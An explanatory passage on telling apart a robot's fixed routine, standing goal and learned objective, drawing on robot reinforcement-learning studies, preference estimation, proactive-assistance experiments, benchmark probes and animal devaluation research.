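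### Better skill under a fixed reward

The same company's π∗0.6 is a clear case of improved skill. It is a vision-language-action model that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, partly through practice on real two-armed robots. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. The reward at each step was

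$$
r_t =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{at the last step of a successful attempt} \\
-C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed attempt} \\
-1 & \text{at every other step,}
\end{cases}
$$

where *C*<sub>fail</sub> is a large constant. The robot does best by succeeding as quickly as possible, and this was as true before the practice as after it.

A success or failure at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which movements helped, so a second network predicts how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast, so its recent actions have a positive advantage. If the second prediction were 1,100, the robot would be 150 steps behind. During training, the model receives each action with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the model receives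 the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This way, the model can learn from poor attempts without imitating them. People also took over during some attempts, and all their corrections received the positive label.

Practice more than doubled the robots' successes per hour at making espresso and folding a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. In one experiment on T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used no human corrections, and the robots completed 50% more folds per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts.

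Another experiment looks more like a change of objective. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers set the collar-up standard and the robot learned to meet it, but somebody who saw only the shirts might conclude that the robot had come to prefer collars facing up.

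The distinction is less clear inside the software. The network that predicts the remaining steps learns from people's judgements of which attempts succeeded, so it must learn what a good fold looks like. If a household supplied those judgements and could revise them, the network would partly estimate what the household wants. In the experiments, however, the raters applied criteria the researchers had chosen for each task.

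Later systems have gained skill faster or across more tasks under the same kind of objective. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small network that adjusts the movements a large model proposes. With 15 minutes of practice data, a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable in a median of 66 time steps, compared with 228 before practice and 146 for people operating the robot remotely. A month later, the company released a general model, π0.7. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that it performs as well as fine-tuned specialist models. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, these include the π∗0.6 specialists for laundry, espresso and boxes. The training data for π0.7 could include slow and failed attempts because each attempt was labeled for quality and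 speed.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) had up to 96 robots pool their attempts. When one robot fails, the software looks for similar moments in successful attempts by any of the robots, and trains the shared model more heavily on what those robots did next. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied training data. The paper states the objective explicitly as the probability of success,

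$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[y(\tau)],$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, τ is an attempt and *y* is 1 if an operator judges it successful and 0 otherwise. Learning changes θ and leaves the definition of *y* alone. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning from deployed robots as having recently become practical at scale, so owners may soon see their robots' skill change after purchase without any change in what the robots are trying to do.

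### Estimating a preference from corrections

To revise its objective, the kitchen robot needs evidence about what its owners want. Suppose it takes a clean mug out of the dishwasher every evening and can put it on the rack or in the cupboard. Let *p* be the chance that the owners want it in the cupboard on a given evening. A simple estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + c}{2 + c + r},$$

where *c* counts the observations in favour of the cupboard and *r* those in favour of the rack. With no evidence, the estimate is 1/2. (In statistical terms, this is the mean of a Beta distribution that starts out uniform.)

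The robot uses the rack for five evenings to see what happens. The owners move the mug to the cupboard on the first, second, fourth and fifth evenings, and leave it on the rack on the third. The estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, 0.67 and finally

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + 4}{2 + 4 + 1} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

If a mug in the right place is worth 1 and a mug in the wrong place 0, the cupboard now has an expected score of 0.71 and the rack 0.29, so on the sixth evening the robot uses the cupboard. The kitchen arrangement it aims for has changed, while its grip and its knowledge of the room are the same as before.

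Then the owners buy a new kettle and want the mugs beside it. Each time the robot puts the mug in the cupboard, they move it to the rack. Over the next four evenings, the estimate falls to 0.63, 0.56, 0.50 and 0.45. If the robot keeps choosing the cupboard when there is a tie, it puts the mug in the wrong place on four evenings before it switches.

The lag grows with the amount of old evidence. After 40 observations for the cupboard and ten for the rack, the same reversal would take 31 evenings. The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.9 before adding each new observation:

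| Evidence before the change | Wrong evenings, nothing forgotten | Wrong evenings, 10% forgotten each time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for the cupboard, 1 for the rack | 4 | 3 |
| 40 for the cupboard, 10 for the rack | 31 | about 5 |

With forgetting, the two counts together never exceed ten, so the robot adapts quickly but can also be misled quickly. If a visiting relative moves the mug to the rack for five evenings, the robot may stop following a habit the owners have had for months. A robot that kept all 50 observations would lower its estimate only from 0.79 to 0.72. The formula gives the same result whether a visitor moved the mug or the owners changed their minds, so whoever sets the rate of forgetting has to guess which is more common.

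The owners' response is also ambiguous. When they left the mug on the rack on the third evening, they may have liked it there, been tired, or not noticed. The estimate gives this the same weight as a correction, even though somebody had to get up to make a correction. It may also be that one owner always moves the mug and the other never does, in which case 0.71 describes neither of them.

### Working backwards from behaviour

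Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In its probabilistic form, the robot considers several possible rewards θ and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto \Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid \theta)\,\Pr(\theta).$$

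Inferring what people want from what they do requires a model of how they act on their preferences. Suppose a robot puts a mug on the rack on five evenings, and somebody moves it to the cupboard on four of them. Assume that the household has one fixed preference and that the two places start out equally likely to be the preferred one. Assume also that somebody moves a mug 80% of the time if it is in the wrong place and 5% of the time if it is in the right place. The five evenings then have probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 if the owners want the cupboard and 0.05⁴ × 0.95 if they want the rack, so the robot should be more than 99.9% sure that they want the cupboard.

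The two estimates are compatible because they use the same data and differ only in what the designer assumes about people. The estimate of 0.71 allows the household to want different places on different evenings, while the second calculation assumes a fixed preference and treats the third evening as a lapse. Although the second robot is more confident, it also needs four corrections to stop favoring the cupboard after the owners buy the kettle, because each correction divides the odds on the cupboard by 16.

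When a robot learns what its owners want, the score that selects its actions changes, so its objective changes in the sense used so far. One could also say that its objective is always to do what the owners want, and that only its belief about what they want changes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses this second description, modeling the person and robot as partners who share a reward that only the person knows at the start. This is a reasonable way to design a robot, but it obscures the difference between learning where the mugs are and learning where they should be.

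The cooperative version also allows people's behaviour to depend on the robot. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, cite a proof that if a robot takes a person's demonstration as fixed, even its best response may not be part of the best joint strategy. For instance, an owner who knows the robot is learning might put a mug away slowly and in full view, which makes tidying less efficient but helps the robot learn. They describe this line of work as limited so far to simulated settings with known rewards.

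### Help that nobody asked for

A household would not want to correct every mug forever. Patel and Chernova study robots that work out for themselves what needs doing, which they call proactive. (In the earlier discussion of standing goals, the word meant acting before a condition fails.) They distinguish three levels by what the robot does not know:

| Level | Does the robot know the goal? | Does it know how the person will act? | Example |
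|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | yes | yes | clear the kitchen while everybody is out |
| Collaborative | yes | no | clear it alongside an owner who may wash or dry next |
| Unprompted | no | no | notice that somebody is about to bake, and fetch the scales |

The levels depend on how much information the robot is missing, regardless of how capable it is. A clumsy robot that guesses what its owner needs is at the unprompted level, while an excellent one that follows a complete instruction is at the reactive level.

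To measure help, Patel and Chernova compare what happens with the robot, ξ, with what would have happened without it, ξ′. *V* is the total value of the goals that get done, and *C* is the cost of everybody's actions:

$$\Delta V - \Delta C = \big[V(\xi) - V(\xi')\big] - \big[C(\xi) - C(\xi')\big].$$

A robot can help by doing work the owner would have done anyway, by achieving something that would not have happened otherwise, or by freeing the owner for other things. It does harm when the owner has to undo its work. This standard is stricter than task completion, because a robot can put the mugs away correctly and still make breakfast harder if the owner is about to use them.

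Nobody can observe the same evening with and without the robot, so Patel and Chernova used a simulator. It replayed the routines of three simulated households over several weeks, and the only actions in those routines were moving objects. They measured help mainly with two percentages of the moves a person would normally make. Net actions saved is the number of moves the robot made unnecessary, minus the number the person made to undo its mistakes. Perturbed actions are moves the person still had to make, but differently, for example because the bowl was in an unexpected place. Suppose clearing up usually takes 20 moves. If the robot saves eight, the person makes one move to undo a mistake, and the person has to move one bowl from an unexpected place, the robot has saved 35% and perturbed 5%.

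### What happened when the users reacted

Earlier methods had done well in offline tests, which compare a robot's predictions with a recording of what a person did. Patel and Chernova retested two of them, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, with simulated users who responded to the robot's actions. One user followed a script, skipping any move the robot had already made. The other used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide whether to leave an object where the robot had put it, return it, or take it somewhere more useful. The scores below are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1, which combine the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of useful opportunities it took.

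| Method | Offline | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

With the language-model user, STREAK's net actions saved was −159.9%, meaning that the robot added about 160 moves for every 100 the user would have made alone. This happened even though Patel and Chernova had capped the robot's actions in this test to keep its behaviour from diverging.

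The collapse came from a feedback loop. Both methods predict what the person will move next, and the robot then makes that move. If it wrongly puts a bowl in the sink, the person takes it out. This leaves the kitchen in a state that the recordings never contained, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong. Every five days the software also retrained on everything that had happened, including the robot's mistakes and their corrections. The log contains bowls going in and out of the sink in the morning, and a model that learns this pattern can cause the robot to repeat it.

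Patel and Chernova give a simple mathematical version. The robot starts with an error rate ε₀, and each error raises the rate by *k*, so after

$$S = \frac{1 - \varepsilon_0}{k}$$

errors it is wrong at every step. With a starting rate of 5% and an increase of one percentage point per error, this takes 95 errors. The first comes after 20 steps on average, but the whole decline takes only about 310 steps, because errors arrive faster and faster. The model assumes that the robot never recovers from an error, which makes collapse inevitable. Real robots can recover, so the model explains how small errors could build up without showing that they must.

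In tests with the scripted user, Patel and Chernova tried to fix the problem by deleting the robot's rejected actions from the training data, but net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1. They suggest that the cleaned data resembled the real situation even less, because the robot still made mistakes but the data no longer showed what followed them.

The GAP method (for grounding, anticipation and planning) predicts a person's goals as well as individual object moves. A language model divides each day's log into activities such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". For each activity, the software builds a graph of the order in which the person usually moves objects. During the day, it keeps 1,000 competing guesses about what the person is doing and reweights them after each move, while a separate network predicts which activities will come next. The planner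 then proposes moves and ranks them by how likely the person is to need them, whether earlier steps are complete, whether the time is right, and whether the person has accepted similar moves before.

With the language-model user, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Net actions saved | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% |
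| Oracle that knows the person's next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% |

GAP achieved about two-fifths of what an oracle with perfect foresight could. Even the oracle could not save every move, because people sometimes make several in quick succession. When GAP helped with a current activity, 62% of its actions were right, compared with 53% when it prepared for one that had not begun. Preparation made up a quarter of its actions.

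GAP mostly learns the person's habits and when to help, rather than an objective. Its activity graphs and forecasts are beliefs about those habits. Its timing rule gives the robot slightly more lead time after each success and cuts the lead time by twice that amount after each reversal, so it settles at the point where the person reverses one move in three. The designers chose that rate, and the rule gives an owner who finds it frustrating no way to change it.

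The record of accepted moves comes closest to a learned preference. For each object and destination, GAP estimates how often the person builds on the robot's placement instead of undoing it. The calculation resembles the one for the mug, but it starts from a more optimistic estimate and multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 each day, so a two-week holiday would remove more than three-quarters of that weight. Acceptance here partly measures convenience, because the language-model user was instructed to minimize its own effort.

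These results are good evidence that offline scores can mislead, but weaker evidence about how much GAP would help a real family, because all the users were simulated. The simulated users did not get annoyed and switch the robot off, or take up new goals. Patel and Chernova give the example of someone who makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns every morning because they are busy, but makes a vegetable omelette once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns. A robot that had learned only the old breakfast would not be ready for the omelette, and their simulator could not represent this change. They also treated every move as equally burdensome, though people may enjoy some chores and hate others.

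### Rules rewritten every night

In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that learns when to help a person at a desk. The person sits down with an empty bowl, pours cereal and milk, eats, works on a laptop, and uses a wet wipe. The robot can bring the cereal and milk, put away the cereal, milk and bowl, and throw out the used wipe.

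A vision-language model looks at recent camera images once a second and picks one of these six tasks or none. Its instruction is always "Proactively help the user before they ask." The model also reads a memory structured as a state machine, with phases such as preparing the meal, eating and working. Each phase contains rules such as "if the person pours cereal, bring the milk". At the end of the day, the same model reviews 200 frames of video, a summary of events and any feedback from the user, then rewrites the memory for the next day without any change to its weights.

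The same cue can then lead to different actions, as with the kitchen robot's phases earlier. A version with a plain list of rules learned to bring milk when the person held the bowl, and kept trying to bring it while the person was eating. The version with phases had no such rule for eating, so it left the milk where it was.

The researchers recorded the routine on five days and labelled 1,146 video frames with the right response. The F1 scores for each task were:

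| Task | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 5 without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring cereal | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bring milk | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Put cereal away | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Put milk away | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Put bowl away | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Throw out wipe | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Memory helped most where the picture alone was ambiguous. An empty bowl in front of somebody who has just sat down is a fairly good reason to bring cereal, and the model without memory did almost as well at this task even though it learned nothing. Memory helped more with milk, because whether that person takes it is a matter of habit. The delay before the robot chose the right task fell from about five seconds to one. The system also became more likely to act when it should have done nothing. It correctly did nothing in 90% of those frames on the first day and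 74% on the fifth. Its score for wiping fell because it chose that task at every opportunity but also at many wrong moments.

Lee and colleagues then changed the routine, so that the person took vitamins with water and drank a Coke while working. They compared a system that kept its memory from the cereal routine unchanged with one that continued to rewrite it. On the first day, the old memory made the rewriting system perform worse than a model with no memory. After one night's revision, it did about as well as a system that had started afresh with the new routine. The system with the unchanged memory continued to do worse than the model with no memory. When the routine changed from vitamins to cereal instead, the rewriting system took until the third day to catch up.

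This is much faster than the mug estimate, because the system edits its rules after one day's video and doesn't need new observations to outnumber months of old counts. The speed could also be a weakness if that day is unusual. The instructions reduce this risk a little by barring the model from deleting a rule just because its cue did not appear that day. Lee and colleagues did not test a routine that changed for one day and then changed back.

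The main test used five days of recordings of one person following one routine, and the researchers chose the correct labels. Because the person in a recording can't react to the system's choices, these are offline scores of the kind that fell sharply in Patel and Chernova's tests, although this system's phases and nightly corrections might make it more robust. In separate trials, the physical arm brought the cereal in nine of ten attempts but the milk in only three, a problem that rewriting the rules can't fix because it doesn't change the arm's skill.

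The system rewrites its rules each night, but the instruction to help before being asked, the list of possible tasks and the instructions for revising the memory are the same on the fifth day as on the first. Bringing vitamins instead of cereal is a new way to follow the old instruction. "Help" is so vague that the rules give it content, so a robot that has learned to bring vitamins has, in effect, learned something about what this person wants. However, the system has no estimate of how much the person likes one outcome compared with another.

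Under the revision instructions, if the person does something that a rule would have had the robot do, the model should normally assume that the rule's trigger was too strict, not that the help was unwanted. It then adds an earlier or more visible cue. If someone likes fetching their own cereal, the robot would therefore bring it sooner and sooner. They could stop this by saying they don't want the help, because the instructions give the user's feedback priority over the model's own judgement. The system would then delete or change a rule, but the next day it would still try to help before anyone asked.

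## Probes that separate the three explanations

The 14 identical evenings in the kitchen don't distinguish between the three explanations, because a timetable, a standing goal and a learned objective all predict that the robot will clear a dirty kitchen at 20:00. To tell them apart, an observer needs a probe, which is a deliberate change to the robot's surroundings or memory for which the explanations predict different responses.

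| Probe | Timetable | Standing goal with checklist | Learned objective | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen before 20:00 | runs the whole routine | inspects, then does no cleaning | does no cleaning, because there is nothing to gain | whether an idle robot has a list or a learned estimate |
| Make a mess at 15:00 | leaves it until 20:00 | clears it at the next check, which may be at 20:00 | clears it once that scores higher than leaving it | why a robot waited, since all three may wait |
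| Set the robot's clock two hours fast | starts at 18:00 | inspects at 18:00 | shifts only if its estimate depends on the clock | whether the clock starts a routine or a check |
| Lock the dishwasher | tries to load it, then stops or goes on to the hob | looks for another way to empty the sink, or reports that it can't | takes the next-best option, which may be to leave the plates | whether a robot that gives up lacks a goal or just lacks another skill |
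| Make the result unwanted | clears as before | clears as before until somebody changes the list | stops once its estimate has changed enough | whether a robot that carries on ever registered the change |
| Change the household's habits for two weeks | same time, same steps | same list, though different items may fail | moves towards the new habits | whether the robot revised its objective or only its timing |
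| Freeze or erase the memory | no change if the schedule survives | no change if the list survives | frozen: stops adapting; erased: goes back to its starting estimate | which contents mattered: facts, timing or preferences |

The observer should record where the robot goes as well as what it cleans. Suppose somebody cleans the kitchen and sets the clock two hours fast. When the clock reads 18:00, the timetable robot wipes the clean hob. The checklist robot may leave its dock, look into the sink and drive back. That trip shows that the clock starts an inspection, but an observer who recorded only cleaning would miss it.

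A probe can also change more than the observer intended. If the owner is still washing up at 19:59, the kitchen is clean but occupied, and a robot that stops for people would stay still for that reason. The owner can avoid this by finishing early and leaving the room. Scattering the clean evenings among ordinary ones also helps, so that a fault lasting several days does not look like a response to the probe.

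### What three clean evenings are worth

Suppose that when the kitchen is already clean, a timetable robot starts cleaning with probability 0.95 and a checklist robot with probability 0.05. The timetable robot occasionally misses its trigger, and the checklist robot occasionally mistakes a reflection for a stain. An observer tries three clean evenings, and the robot cleans on one of them. The evidence then favours the standing goal over the timetable by

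$$\frac{3 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^2}{3 \times 0.95 \times 0.05^2} \approx \frac{0.1354}{0.0071} \approx 19.$$

If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 19 to 1 in favour of the standing goal. Each idle evening multiplies the odds by 19 and each evening of cleaning divides them by 19, so the one evening of cleaning cancels one of the two idle evenings. If the timetable was nine times as likely beforehand, the odds are now 19 to 9, or about 2 to 1, in favour of the standing goal.

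The 14 ordinary evenings don't change the odds between the two explanations, because "clear" was equally probable under both on each evening.

The learned objective also predicts an idle robot in a clean kitchen. If we give it the same 0.05 probability of the robot being active and start all three explanations at one-third, observing the robot idle once lowers the timetable to about 2.6% and raises the other two to about 48.7% each. More clean evenings would not separate those two, so the observer would have to make the result unwanted or change the household's habits.

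The figure of 19 depends on the assumed probabilities. With 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, the same three evenings give odds of only 4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the evenings are independent. If a pram was blocking the dock on both idle evenings, the robot would have stayed put whatever its program, so those evenings would not help distinguish the explanations. The only remaining evidence would be the evening of cleaning, which favours the timetable by 19 to 1.

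The odds also compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of. Under the standing goal, a robot would clean on exactly one of three evenings only 13.5% of the time. A robot that cleaned at random on a third of evenings would do so 44% of the time. The ordinary evenings make that explanation very unlikely, because such a robot would clear the kitchen 14 times in a row only about once in 4.8 million attempts. A more plausible alternative is a checklist robot whose camera wrongly flags clean surfaces much more often than one evening in twenty.

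### Robot policies that repeat their training

Some robotics test results are uninformative in the same way as the 14 evenings. Many vision-language-action models succeed at more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, but its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. A model could therefore score highly either by finding the object named in the instruction or by repeating movements from its training.

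*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by changing the scenes. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still reached for its usual place and grasped the air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. Its movements hardly changed when they replaced the instruction with random letters. Two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual position. The third, π0.5, tolerated moves of up to about 0.4 units.

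*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) kept the scene the same and changed the goal by naming a different object that was already there. In nearly all runs, the robot still went for the original object.

Some changes are poor probes because a model that repeats its training also passes them. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO's overall score includes tests that alter objects or reword instructions but keep the layout and task the same. Changes to position and task are more informative. RageVLA's policy trained on scenes with every object in a random place, and its success rate falls far more slowly than that of π0.5 as objects move. Giving the policy false object positions also changes its movements in the original scenes, which is direct evidence that it uses the positions.

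These results concern the skills in a robot's middle layer. A kitchen robot could have a standing goal at the top and, underneath, a grasping skill that repeats its training. If somebody moved a mug ten centimetres, the checklist would correctly record the change, but the arm would miss the mug every time. An observer who saw only the arm might conclude that the whole robot was following a fixed routine.

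### Making the result unwanted

This probe comes from research on animals. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to be pursuing the food, but it may only have learned to press when it sees the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other.

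The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, caused the aversion.

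Finally, the rats had the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The test had to withhold the food because a rat that pressed and received a pellet it now disliked could have learned on the spot to press less. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it already knew: that pressing had produced pellets and that pellets were now unpleasant. The control group had also developed an aversion, so illness in general can't explain the difference.

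Owners could copy this design by telling the robot at breakfast that they want the dishes left to soak that night, then leaving it alone at 20:00. If they waited and complained as it picked up a plate, it might stop only because of the complaint. The first evening is the most informative because nobody has yet reacted to how the robot handles the new request. As a control, on another day they could make an equally firm request about something else, such as leaving the newspapers in the hall. A robot that clears fewer dishes after either request may become cautious whenever somebody criticizes it.

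The comparison with rats doesn't hold for the checklist robot. Lithium chloride changed what the pellets were worth to the rat, but a fixed list stays the same when the owners change their minds. The checklist robot therefore keeps clearing the dishes, as the timetable robot does, even though it is pursuing a goal. To make an empty sink worthless to this robot, somebody has to remove the empty sink from its list. The robot should then leave the dishes and still wipe the hob.

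### Disputes about the test

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it becomes less frequent when its outcome loses value, and a habit if it persists. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, once after it had filled up on the flavour it had worked for and once after it had filled up on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

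After long training, rats in several experiments kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, which fits the usual account that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that this result does not always replicate in animals. It can also depend on how often rewards arrive. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats were sensitive to the loss of value when a reward became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when one became available every 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule had also received more rewards in total, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the rate.

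Habits have been even harder to induce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and checked whether students still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of the five experiments.

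Another test changes how the action affects the outcome but keeps the outcome's value the same. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three experiments in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely. People who had practiced for three days reduced their key presses as much as people who had practiced less.

A newer dispute is about whether people who keep responding still want the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of them do. In their experiment, 107 people pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount of real money. The researchers then announced that gold would reduce the payment. A cluster analysis put 71 people in a group that clearly adjusted to the change. The other 36 adjusted less and rated the devalued reward as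 more pleasant than the first group did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the announcement. Contrary to the usual account, the group that adjusted included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies, in which participants had eaten one of the foods until they were full. The less a person's liking for that food had fallen, the less their behaviour changed. The correlations in all three data sets were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably doesn't explain everyone who persisted. But it is a good reason to check that the change registered before calling a behaviour a habit. We could check this in the kitchen robot by asking it to repeat the request about soaking, or by looking for the request in its memory.

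Making a reward less attractive can also affect one action in a sequence but not another. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after drinking it, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to make the sugar water less attractive. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats treated straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, some rats tasted the sugar water again before the test, and this did reduce the first action. Whether a rat looked goal-directed therefore depended on which action the researchers counted and on whether the rat had tasted the sugar water again.

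A layered robot could show a similar split. Its foundation model might stop running the dishwasher because the owners want the plates left to soak, while a separately trained tidying skill keeps collecting plates. The observer should count the two actions separately.

### Forty repeats by one wasp

One of the best-known stories about mindless behaviour comes from a similar probe. A female digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to look around, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look again, and in the popular version she repeats this however many times the cricket is moved.

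*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 reported moving one wasp's cricket 40 times. Fabre also described another colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, but most later accounts left this out. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 book brought the story to cognitive science, also left out Fabre's name and a conflicting result mentioned in his own source. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made Wooldridge's version famous.

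The conflicting result came from George and Elizabeth Peckham in the United States, whose wasp broke the pattern on the fifth trial one day and after seven repeats on another. The largest test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's from 1985. Brockmann moved the prey to 15 different places for each of 31 wasps:

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
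| dragged the prey in before the end | 10 |
| gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

If Brockmann had tested only one of the 12 persistent wasps, the result would have seemed to confirm Fabre's. Forty trials with one wasp are good evidence of how that wasp behaved that day, but weak evidence of how wasps behave in general. Three trials with the Peckhams' wasp would have been too few to reveal the change in its behaviour. Likewise, a robot that wipes a clean hob on three evenings may stop on the fifth, and another robot of the same model may behave differently because it has been used by a different family.

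The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to pull the prey in, and a wasp that pulled it straight in could get it stuck. The wasp may also be looking again for parasites. A robot might likewise wipe a hob that looks clean because its cameras can't see a thin film of grease. The observer should check whether anything came off on the cloth before calling the wiping pointless.

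A recent study of a related wasp suggests that the inspection itself matters. For *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to heath sand-wasps at different points in the nesting cycle. These wasps look after up to nine burrows at once. After inspecting one, a wasp may bring more food, wait because the egg has not hatched, abandon the burrow, or empty it and start again. Whether a wasp accepted a caterpillar depended strongly on what she had found in the burrow. They report both fixed and flexible responses, so neither "automaton" nor "planner" describes the whole animal well.

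### Where behavioural tests run out

Many real robots would not fit one column of the table. The layered robot from the first section would start at a different time if somebody shifted its clock, do no work in a clean kitchen, and leave the frying pan to soak after enough corrections. Each response reflects a different mechanism, so a single classification for the whole robot would lose information.

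The desk robot built by Lee and colleagues revises its rules only during a nightly review. An observer who complained at breakfast would see no effect at lunch, but an overnight test would detect the revision. After a change of routine, the robot did worse with its memory frozen than with no memory at all, which shows that its ability to adapt depended on those revisions.

Timing can also make one mechanism look like another. If the checklist robot inspects the kitchen only at 20:00, it leaves the afternoon mess until then, and its cleaning time shifts with its clock, just like a timetable robot's. If it checks every half hour, it could respond to a mess made at 14:58 two minutes later, as if a sensor had triggered it. Making several messes at different times would settle this. A robot that responds at 15:30 to messes made at 15:04, 15:11 and 15:26 is checking on the half hour, whereas one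 that responds two minutes after each mess has an event trigger.

There is also a limit that no number of trials removes. Take any finite record of histories and actions, (*h*₁, *a*₁) to (*h*ₙ, *a*ₙ), in which the same history always led to the same action. A programmer could write a table with

$$\pi(h_i) = a_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n,$$

and fill in anything at all for other histories. The table reproduces the record perfectly, without a goal or an estimate anywhere in it. If 20 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen affect what the robot does, there are 1,048,576 possible situations, and testing one per evening would take about 2,870 years.

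In practice, observers prefer the checklist explanation because it is much shorter than such a table and predicts what the robot will do in untested situations. Surprising probes strengthen the case for it. If somebody hides a dirty plate in the fruit bowl and the robot finds and loads it, a table could explain this only if its programmer had thought of plates in fruit bowls or written a more general rule.

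Simplicity does not always decide the matter. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They also point out that any agent has a description as a device that turns inputs into outputs. If the observer measures simplicity by length and ignores computing time, this description is longer by at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter that works out actions from goals. When the descriptions are nearly equal, the verdict depends on how plausible the observer found each one to begin with. (Their method scores whole trajectories, which is a matter for the next section.)

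### When to look inside

Logs become necessary when a robot learns more slowly than the probe lasts. Consider the mug estimate from the previous section, with 40 observations for the cupboard and ten for the rack. If the household uses the rack for two weeks and the robot forgets nothing, the estimate for the cupboard goes from

$$\frac{41}{52} \approx 0.79 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{41}{66} \approx 0.62.$$

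The robot puts the mug in the cupboard on all 14 evenings because the estimate never falls below one half. Its behaviour looks fixed, even though the stored estimate is falling.

Logs are also the quickest way to find out why a robot stayed on its dock, because a missed trigger and a decision not to act look the same to an observer.

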